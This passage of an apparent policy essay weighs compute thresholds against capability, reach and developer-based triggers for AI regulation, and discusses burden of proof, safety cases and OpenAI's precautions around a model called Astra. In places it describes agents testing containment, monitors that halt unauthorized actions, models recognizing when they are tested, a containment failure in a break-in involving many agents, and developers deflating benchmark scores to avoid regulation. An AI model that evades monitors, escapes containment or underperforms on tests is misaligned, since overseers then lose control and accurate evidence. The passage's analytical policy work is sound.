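The evaluation is equally accurate in all three rows. It is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a harmless one (80% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Among all 1,000 models, the odds start at 5 to 995 and rise to only about 1 to 25. Among the 30 models already flagged, they start at 4 to 26 and rise to 32 to 26. A regulator who tested every model would have to investigate about a hundred false alarms to find four real ones, and developers would soon start to dismiss alarms.

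The price is that the misses compound. If the filter passes on a share $f$ of the dangerous models and the evaluation catches a share $e$ of those, then

$$\text{share caught} = f \times e = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

The two stages together catch 64% of the dangerous models, although each one alone catches 80%. Of the 1.8 dangerous models missed on average, one never reaches the evaluators and 0.8 pass the test. Better evaluations can only help with the second group, so even a perfect test would leave one dangerous model in five unexamined.

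Dropping the filter altogether would take 970 more evaluations to catch 0.8 more dangerous models, or roughly 1,200 evaluations for each extra catch, which is very expensive with in-depth tests. Lowering the threshold until it flags 100 models achieves the same gain with 70 more evaluations, or about 88 for each extra catch. This works only because the fifth dangerous model in the example is just below the original threshold. If it were a small specialized model near the bottom of the list, a regulator would have to lower the threshold almost to zero to flag it.

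### Assumptions behind the two stages

The case for two stages therefore depends on most dangerous models being large. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and look partly to other laws to deal with them. An article in Transformer suggests a catch-all that appeared in versions of SB 1047, which would require developers to also evaluate any model about as capable as those above the threshold. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", and it is somewhat circular, because someone has to test a small model to learn that it performs like a large one. Cheap public benchmarks might be enough for that first comparison. The EU's version, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, has the same problem.

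The evaluations also have to be sensitive. Heim and Koessler argue that it is hard to prove a capability absent and that tests may miss a large number of dangerous models. They give this as a reason not to use capability tests as the first filter, but a miss in the second stage is at least as serious, because a regulator may then let the developer drop its precautions. If the evaluation in the example caught only half of the dangerous models that reached it, the two stages together would catch 40% of all dangerous models.

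Tests that miss dangers in one generation of models can also affect oversight of the next. Transformer proposes testing each new wave of larger models and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. Heim and Koessler likewise expect the threshold to rise if regulators learn that the models it covers pose little risk. Raising it is sensible if the tests are good, but a wave of dangerous models could pass poor tests, and regulators would then exempt the next models of that size from testing altogether.

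Finally, someone has to act on the results. If developers or regulators respond properly to three in four alarms, the share of dangerous models that they both catch and deal with falls from 64% to 48%. They also have to allow for error, because almost half the alarms in the example are false. By Heim and Koessler's own rule, a first alarm would justify further tests and temporary limits on access more easily than a permanent ban.

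In 2024 Heim and Koessler hoped that the EU would specify in advance which mitigations follow from which evaluation results. They wrote that unless the codes of practice did this, the AI Act's general duty to mitigate seemed to go further than a compute threshold should. In the version they sketched, the codes would set capability thresholds to sort models into lower and higher systemic risk, with stricter measures for the higher-risk models. The Code of Practice that the EU published a year later requires the evaluations but lets each developer define its own risk tiers.

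## The view that safeguards should apply until evidence removes them

A regulator could instead require safeguards as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, and let the developer drop them once evaluations show that the model doesn't need them. When the results are clear, the outcome is much the same as if safeguards were required only after evaluations showed a need for them. A model that plainly helps novices make a pathogen, for example, ends up with safeguards either way. When the results are inconclusive, the safeguards stay because the developer has to show that the model is safe, whereas the model would be left unrestricted if the regulator had to show that it was dangerous.

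Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, lean towards putting the burden of proof on developers. They would "err on the side of safety" where data are scarce and recommend "affirmative safety", meaning rules that require developers to demonstrate that their models are safe.

### When a test is inconclusive

Suppose a regulator decides that a model needs strict safeguards if it raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by at least 15 percentage points. In an uplift trial, 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with a web search and 13 of 50 succeed with the model. The measured uplift is 6 points, but with so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about −10 to +22 points.

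Raman and colleagues describe two ways to judge such a result. An evaluator can check whether the average uplift is below the threshold, which it is here, or whether the upper end of the interval is below it, which it isn't. The second rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the regulator had the burden instead, it would have to show that the lower end of the interval was above 15, and in this trial the lower end is far below that.

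When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues want a larger trial. If 400 volunteers in each group succeeded at the same rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0 to 12 points, and the developer could drop the safeguards. So the burden of proof also affects who has a reason to pay for the 700 extra volunteers, and whether the model is sold without safeguards during the trial.

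### Weighing the two mistakes

The case for safeguards first compares the cost of missing a dangerous model with the cost of burdening a harmless one. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm that a safeguard would avert if it is, and $C$ the cost of keeping the safeguard. A regulator should keep it as long as

$$p \times H > C$$

In the earlier example, a compute threshold flagged 30 models, 4 of them dangerous. The evaluation caught 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose that filters and identity checks cost $20 million per model, that a long delay in release costs $300 million, and that either measure would prevent $2 billion of harm from a dangerous model.

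| Evidence about the model | Probability of danger | Expected harm averted | Keep the filters? | Keep the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold, untested | 13% | $267 million | Yes | No |
| Failed the evaluation | 55% | $1.1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Passed the evaluation | 3.3% | $66 million | Yes | No |
| Passed two independent evaluations | 0.75% | $15 million | No | No |

About 24 of the 30 models pass the evaluation, and on average 0.8 of those, or about one in thirty, are dangerous. The filters are worth keeping when that share is above one in a hundred, so a single pass is not enough to justify removing them. The delay is justified only after a model fails a test. With these numbers, the rule supports applying the less burdensome safeguards by default and waiting for evidence before applying the more burdensome ones, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

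The figures are invented, and for real models both $p$ and $H$ are mostly guesses. The calculation also leaves out timing, which strengthens the case for precaution because a regulator can lift an unnecessary filter later, but nobody can get stolen weights back. Similarly, Raman and colleagues note that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, whereas copies of published weights stay in circulation. They suggest setting the capability threshold for models with published weights well below human expert level, perhaps halfway to it. They would also ignore a model's built-in refusals when applying some thresholds, because users can get round refusals with prompts or remove them by fine-tuning.

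Developers also hold most of the evidence. A developer knows which tests it ran, how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities and what its staff noticed in daily use, while a regulator has to ask. Even so, developers can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations missed and that appeared only when employees began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A regulator that had to prove the danger beforehand would have had even less evidence.

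### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI has applied a precautionary default to its own models several times. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors and set up procedures for acting against users who abused it.

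By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The safeguards included trained refusals, automated classifiers that look for misuse, and restricted access to some advanced security work.

The next case involved a higher capability level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard.

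OpenAI also extended a monitoring rule to all of Astra's work with tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the burden-of-proof argument to individual alerts, since an unexplained alert is enough reason to pause the work.

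Some of the pauses that summer had a second cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. The company stopped some reinforcement learning, or training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer.

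OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the firmer evidence that the company had by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule this out.

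OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later. OpenAI had added stronger refusals and monitors that can halt unauthorized actions, and it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. In both cases OpenAI lifted a restriction because it judged other safeguards sufficient. It had no evidence that the model was harmless, and by September it had strong evidence that the model was not.

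Astra illustrates why waiting for proof can be risky, because its weights needed protection before the tests were complete. But in these cases OpenAI acted on test results and expert judgement, not on training compute. The cases therefore support taking precautions at early signs of danger more than they support basing safeguards on a FLOP count.

### Safety cases

If developers carry the burden of proof, the usual proposal is that they meet it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. The context matters a great deal for AI, because a good argument for offering a model through a monitored online service may fail completely once the model's weights are public.

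*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. For much more powerful systems, it might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Capability evaluations mainly support the first kind. After OpenAI concluded that Astra could break into well-protected systems, it needed to argue from controls and the model's behaviour.

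To build a safety case, the developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the main claim is that releasing a model won't appreciably increase attacks on hospital networks. One smaller claim might be that criminals can't get the model to help them, with its refusal rate as evidence. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

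An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be $1 - 0.915^{10}$, or about 59%. The developer would therefore need to make and support another claim, for example that its monitors block an account after two or three attempts. A properly constructed safety case should expose this gap, which a test score alone can hide.

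On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and should set limits beyond which training must stop. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

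卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's review procedure. A colleague writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

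These rules put the burden of proof on OpenAI's training team. Auditors would get enough access to check the team's argument, but the company's own leaders hold the veto. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases.

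On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is calculated from the model's loss, so it is more closely related to capability than compute is, but it doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

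### Objections and replies

A precautionary default imposes costs on harmless models as well as dangerous ones. In the example, putting $20 million of filters and checks on each of the 30 untested models costs $600 million, of which $520 million is spent on the 26 harmless ones. That is still worthwhile if it averts $8 billion of harm from the other four. Delaying all 30 would cost $9 billion, which is more than the harm averted.

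Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also wrongly interrupt users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that new monitoring in OpenAI's own systems adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, and that stricter security rules have significantly delayed research.

Safeguards can also keep a model from people who would use it for protection. If the filters prevent $2 billion of attacks but deprive security teams of tools that would have prevented $1.5 billion, then $H$ is only $0.5 billion. The expected benefit after one passed test falls from $66 million to about $17 million, so the filters are no longer worth $20 million. For Astra, OpenAI's approach is to open the advanced functions gradually to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This reduces the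 loss of protection, although a small hospital's security team may wait a long time for access.

Developers may also have little reason to test well. A company that must apply the safeguards anyway might skip the expensive trials, so nobody learns what its model can do. A company eager to remove them might look for a test its model is sure to pass. Raman and colleagues also warn that developers may avoid sensitive tests if any detectable increase in capability counts against them. The researchers would treat a small increase as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of intolerable risk.

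The decision rule partly answers this. Suppose a test is useless because it flags 10% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A model that passes is as likely to be dangerous as it was before, 13%, so the safeguards stay and the developer has paid for a test that gained it nothing. Under a default of no safeguards, the same test would leave 90% of dangerous models without them. Requiring safeguards by default therefore gives developers a reason to use good tests, but only if the regulator can tell a good test from a bad one. It gives a company no reason to test if the safeguards are cheap enough for the company to accept, so the law would still have to require evaluations separately.

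The most serious objection is that temporary safeguards may never lapse. Officials who remove a safeguard before a disaster will be blamed, while hardly anyone will notice if they keep an unnecessary one. Weighing costs against possible harm can also give them a reason to keep it. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, filters costing $20 million are worth keeping until the probability of danger falls below 1 in 50,000. A model from the example would have to pass six independent evaluations to bring the probability that low. Evaluations of AI models often share methods and blind spots, so six independent ones would be hard to find.

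This is why Heim and Koessler insist that precautions based on compute be removable. A company should be able to relax security measures once it establishes that its model stays below a specific level of capability or is otherwise safe enough. They regard the AI Act's rebuttal procedure as one way to remove precautions, though its early deadline makes it hard to use. A regulator could make such a procedure more dependable by publishing the required evidence in advance and setting a deadline for its decision.

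A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon once the evidence supports removing it, but lifting a six-month delay doesn't recover the sales already lost. This is a good reason to exclude long delays from the default safeguards and rely on measures such as monitoring, access checks and security for the weights.

Those measures should not all be removed on the same evidence either. A developer can switch a filter back on if a regulator lifts it too soon, but the theft of a model's weights cannot be undone, so the security of the weights should be the last safeguard to be relaxed. The evidence should also come from someone other than the developer where possible. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after its own agents had tried to break out of the new containment and the company had fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI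 training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

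## The view that compute is the wrong trigger

Both approaches described so far use training compute as the trigger, whether safeguards wait for test results or apply from the start. Critics would instead use what a model can do, how many people use it, how it behaves in safety tests, or which company built it. The choice matters because evaluators examine only the models that the trigger selects. In the earlier example, one dangerous model in five fell below the compute threshold, so even a perfect evaluation could not have caught it.

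### Starting with capability

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of hard-coded thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

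If the relationship keeps changing, any number written into law will go out of date. The difficulty of predicting abilities is a weaker objection to compute thresholds. It is a good reason not to ban models for being large, but Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger only testing, and unpredictable abilities are a good reason to test large models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests updating thresholds as the technology changes, adding other criteria and clarifying the rules for counting FLOP. Cohere builds models, so it has a stake in where thresholds are set, but many defenders of compute thresholds would accept all of these changes.

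A regulator could go further and measure capability directly. The AI Act's systemic-risk class is for models that match the most advanced ones, and compute only creates a presumption that a model does. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, show how to check this with benchmark scores. Their study is one of six by outside experts that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) released in October 2025, along with the one by Erben and colleagues on compute. The method has five steps:

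1. Choose benchmarks that cover different skills. The worked example uses MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval (programming). The full proposal adds two tests in which the model works as a programming agent.
2. Run them on many models, 33 in the example, and put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
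3. Standardize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that benchmarks with different scales become comparable.
4. Find the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single number captures 69% of the variation in the table. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.
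5. Pick a reference model on the border of the class, and count every model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities.

With benchmark results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the example gives

$$\text{score} = 2.60\,P + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,M + 1.98\,H - 5.25$$

where $P$, $G$, $M$ and $H$ are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH and HumanEval. The reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Its score is 0.99 (the rounded weights printed here give 0.98), so 0.99 becomes the line.

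Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, below the line, although its training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83, above it. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the threshold. A regulator that relied on compute would examine Llama and overlook DeepSeek-V3, while one that relied on this line would do the opposite.

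The result depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and wrote that by July 2025 a stronger model would be more realistic. If the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, the line would be 2.79 and neither model would reach it. Where to put the line is a policy decision that can't be made on statistical grounds.

Defenders of compute thresholds object that capability evaluations are too slow and expensive to run on every model. This screen largely avoids that problem. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues would avoid any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run on a model or takes a skilled person more than three days. Testing of weak models could also stop early, for example after a score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The ranking is fairly stable, since dropping any one of the four benchmarks leaves about 96% of model pairs in the same order.

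However, a badly run test can put a strong model near the bottom. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault, and a developer wanting to avoid regulation could produce a similar one deliberately. Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator specify exactly how to run each benchmark, and replace the developer's score with its own if the same method gave it a substantially higher one. They also expect developers to dislike publishing low scores, because customers see them.

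The benchmarks and thresholds would also need regular revision. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating them every six months, because the Act defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models. One of the proposed benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, lasted only a few months before OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of its tests reject correct solutions. As the thresholds rise, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen could leave the class just because newer models have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

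Like any capability test, the screen also comes too late to show a regulator whose weights need protection during training.

### Starting with reach or safety tests

Another JRC study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), proposes looking at a model's reach, defined as the number of people who interact with it directly. The main concern is bias. A chat assistant that tends to argue against regulating AI makes little difference with a thousand users, but with fifty million it could shift public opinion, even if it isn't especially capable.

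Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model to many people report each month how many users sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the figures for each model, since dozens of companies may offer the same one. They expect reporting to start at thousands of users, and a model's reach to count towards systemic risk at millions. They reject download counts because these don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are talking to.

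The AI Act already takes some account of a model's reach. Röttger and colleagues note that, under the Act's criteria for designating models, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Reach is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, though, because one criminal group with access to a capable model may be enough to shut down a hospital. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think bias is almost certainly causing harm now. They also point out that some duties for systemic-risk models, such as protecting the weights, do little about bias. Reach therefore works better as an additional reason to test a model for bias than as a replacement for compute.

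Safety benchmarks test more directly for dangerous behaviour, such as whether a model helps with a chemical weapon when asked. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that combines these benchmarks with tests of general capability. He argues that a highly capable model may pose little risk, and that a model well behind the most capable ones may still be dangerous if it readily helps with cyberattacks.

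Vanschoren would run the tests in two rounds to save money. Every general-purpose model would first get cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Models that exceed a minimum level of capability, or that are intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would then get detailed tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

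This arrangement could miss the models that Vanschoren is worried about. A mediocre general model that was unusually good at cyberattacks would score poorly on the capability benchmarks and might raise no concern about manipulation or loss of control. It would then not get the detailed cyber tests unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. Adding a short cyber test and a short biology test to the first round would fix much of this problem with little extra work.

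Vanschoren acknowledges that the field of safety evaluation is immature. A survey he cites covers 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow, and developers lack common standards for running them. A safety benchmark often measures whether a model will answer a dangerous question, so a developer could stay out of the class by training the model to refuse. If the developer then published the weights, users could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

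### Starting with the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to companies instead of models. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its frontier work, including its handling of small models.

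Ball and Ramakrishnan first challenge the assumption that dangerous models will be the ones with the most training compute. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. A threshold based on the developer's spending would have covered both models because OpenAI made them.

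Some risks also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal the details of a powerful new training method from a careless developer and use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere, and no evaluation of the developer's own models would reveal that weakness. Or a company might have one model that is a skilled agent but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that does. Each could look safe when tested alone, but someone could combine them. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument well, because hundreds of agents took part and the failure of OpenAI's containment mattered at least as much as what any one copy of a model could do.

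Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. American regulators approve medicines one by one because a drug changes little after it is made, but they supervise many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Companies and their budgets also change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

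There is also a good argument against capability triggers. If finding a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. A spending threshold applies regardless of the test results.

A developer with a budget of $50 million could publish the weights of a dangerous model and stay far below the $1 billion spending threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover the start-ups that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to exempt. Lawyers could also argue over which salaries and chips count as spending on advanced AI, much as they might argue over which operations count as training.

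A large developer may also train many models in a year, so a regulator that selects companies still has to decide which models need the most thorough testing. Training compute is an obvious way to choose. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for hybrids, in which a model with certain properties brings its developer's wider activities under the rules. California's SB 53 is already close to this, because it combines a compute test with a revenue test and has rules on internal use.

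Some American proposals go further towards supervising companies. A plan in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organization whose rules legally bind every frontier developer. A supervising agency and then the federal courts would hear appeals. The organization could revise its tests without waiting for a legislature, but it would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

### Which operations to count

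Compute thresholds were easier to apply when pre-training took about 99% of training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20%, and that many expected it to grow. Much of the increase comes from reinforcement learning.

Post-training's share of total compute can decide whether a model is covered. A model with $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of pre-training stays below the EU's threshold if post-training accounts for 1% of the total, but crosses it if the share is 20%, because the total is then $8.5 \times 10^{24} / 0.8 \approx 1.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Under a law that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, the model would not be covered in either case.

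Ball and Ramakrishnan ask harder questions, such as whether repeated operations count twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether daily use becomes training if a model keeps learning after release. A covered model might also find a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to build an equally capable model below the threshold. Regulators can answer these questions, but two American states might answer them differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered.

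The complications also weaken one of the best arguments for a compute trigger, which is that outsiders can check it. Billing records show how many hours the chips ran, but not whether those hours went into the finished model, a failed experiment or artificial training data.

Computation at the time of use is even harder to include in a threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The same weights might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. This computation can also make up for only a limited amount of missing training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of the extra computation if given 100,000 times the usual amount. One possible fix is to keep a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP for pre-training and add a lower one for some other systems.

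Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the more capable model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes what regulators would lose if pre-training stopped driving progress. As long as pre-training drives progress, regulators can see who is building larger models by tracking chips and energy, and can roughly predict how capable the models will be.

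### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of algorithmic progress that implies the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold each year, with an uncertainty range from about 1.7-fold to sixfold. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would fall, and what the final training run would cost at the chip-rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

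| Fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | About $260,000 |
| Sixfold a year | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ | About $32,000 |

Today's run would cost about $7 million. The figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and an average rate of progress may not hold for a specific ability such as planning a cyberattack. Still, at either rate a university department could afford the final run within three years, and its compute would be far below the EU's threshold.

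A developer can use even less compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models may keep capable models below the thresholds.

The number of models crossing the threshold grows each year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will have exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded $10^{26}$. A regulator with the capacity to examine thirty models closely would struggle to examine 165.

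No single change to the threshold solves both problems. Raising it to $10^{26}$ FLOP would roughly halve the forecast workload but exempt more capable models. Lowering it to $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to keep up with threefold progress would bring it close to $10^{23}$ FLOP, and Pistillo and colleagues already counted more than 200 models above that level.

Effective compute would correct for the drift in principle. If methods had improved 27-fold, a model trained with $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would count as $10^{25}$ FLOP. Heim and Koessler call the measure highly promising and want more research on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that laws include a way to replace the metric a threshold uses, as well as to update its value.

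### Misjudged models and missed models

Critics of compute thresholds often conflate two errors. A threshold can rank large models wrongly, and it can miss a dangerous model that falls below it. Only the second error exempts a model from evaluation.

Training compute ranks GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order. Both are probably above $10^{25}$ FLOP, so EU law requires evaluations of both, and these can show that GPT-5 is more capable. If Llama 3.1 405B is less capable than its training compute suggests, including it leads to some unnecessary testing. Such cases do little harm when a law uses compute only to choose which models to test, but they would be a serious objection to a law that banned models for their size.

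DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini are examples of capable models that a threshold may leave out. Even if neither is dangerous, a dangerous model could fall below it in the same way. In the earlier example, the two stages caught 64% of the dangerous models. If drift moved one more dangerous model below the threshold, they would catch $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$. Perfect tests would raise that only to 60%.

A compute threshold can still give regulators some warning. The largest developers use the better methods too, so a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a model well above the threshold. Suppose evaluators first find such an ability in a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP could do so after about 25 months. If it fell sixfold, that would take about 15 months. A regulator could use that time to lower the threshold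 or help hospitals repair their networks. Distillation could shorten the warning, and there might be no warning of a small specialized model's ability if no larger model had it first.

The EU AI Act offers another remedy by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

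The Commission has to notice a model before it can use this power, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to report it. Hobbhahn and colleagues' benchmark screen could help. Running four benchmarks on 200 publicly available models would cost at most $800,000 at their limit of $1,000 per benchmark for each model, and less if weak models were dropped early. The AI Office could then investigate the few unexpectedly strong ones. The screen would supplement the compute threshold, which is also how Heim and Koessler see capability thresholds. They call the debate over whether compute or capability thresholds are better "misguided".

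A general screen would probably miss a model whose only unusual strength was in biology. The designation power also covers only general-purpose models, so a specialized tool for designing proteins could fall outside it, however dangerous it was. Biden's executive order had a lower threshold for such tools, but the AI Act has none. And if a developer has published a model's weights, designation comes too late to restrict the copies people have downloaded.

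## Whether an evaluation can show that a capability is absent

A regulator who lets a developer drop a safeguard, or never asks for one, usually relies on the fact that evaluators tried and failed to get something dangerous out of the model. The earlier examples assumed that an evaluation catches 80% of the dangerous models it examines. If weaker testing caught only 50%, about 25 of the 30 models above the threshold would pass and 2 of those would be dangerous, so one in thirteen passing models would be dangerous instead of one in thirty. The real catch rate is hard to measure because a dangerous model that passes looks just like a harmless one until someone misuses it.

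### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, and no later test can undo that finding. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have needed a tool that the evaluators didn't provide, run out of computation, misread the instructions, refused, or given a correct answer that the grading program rejected.

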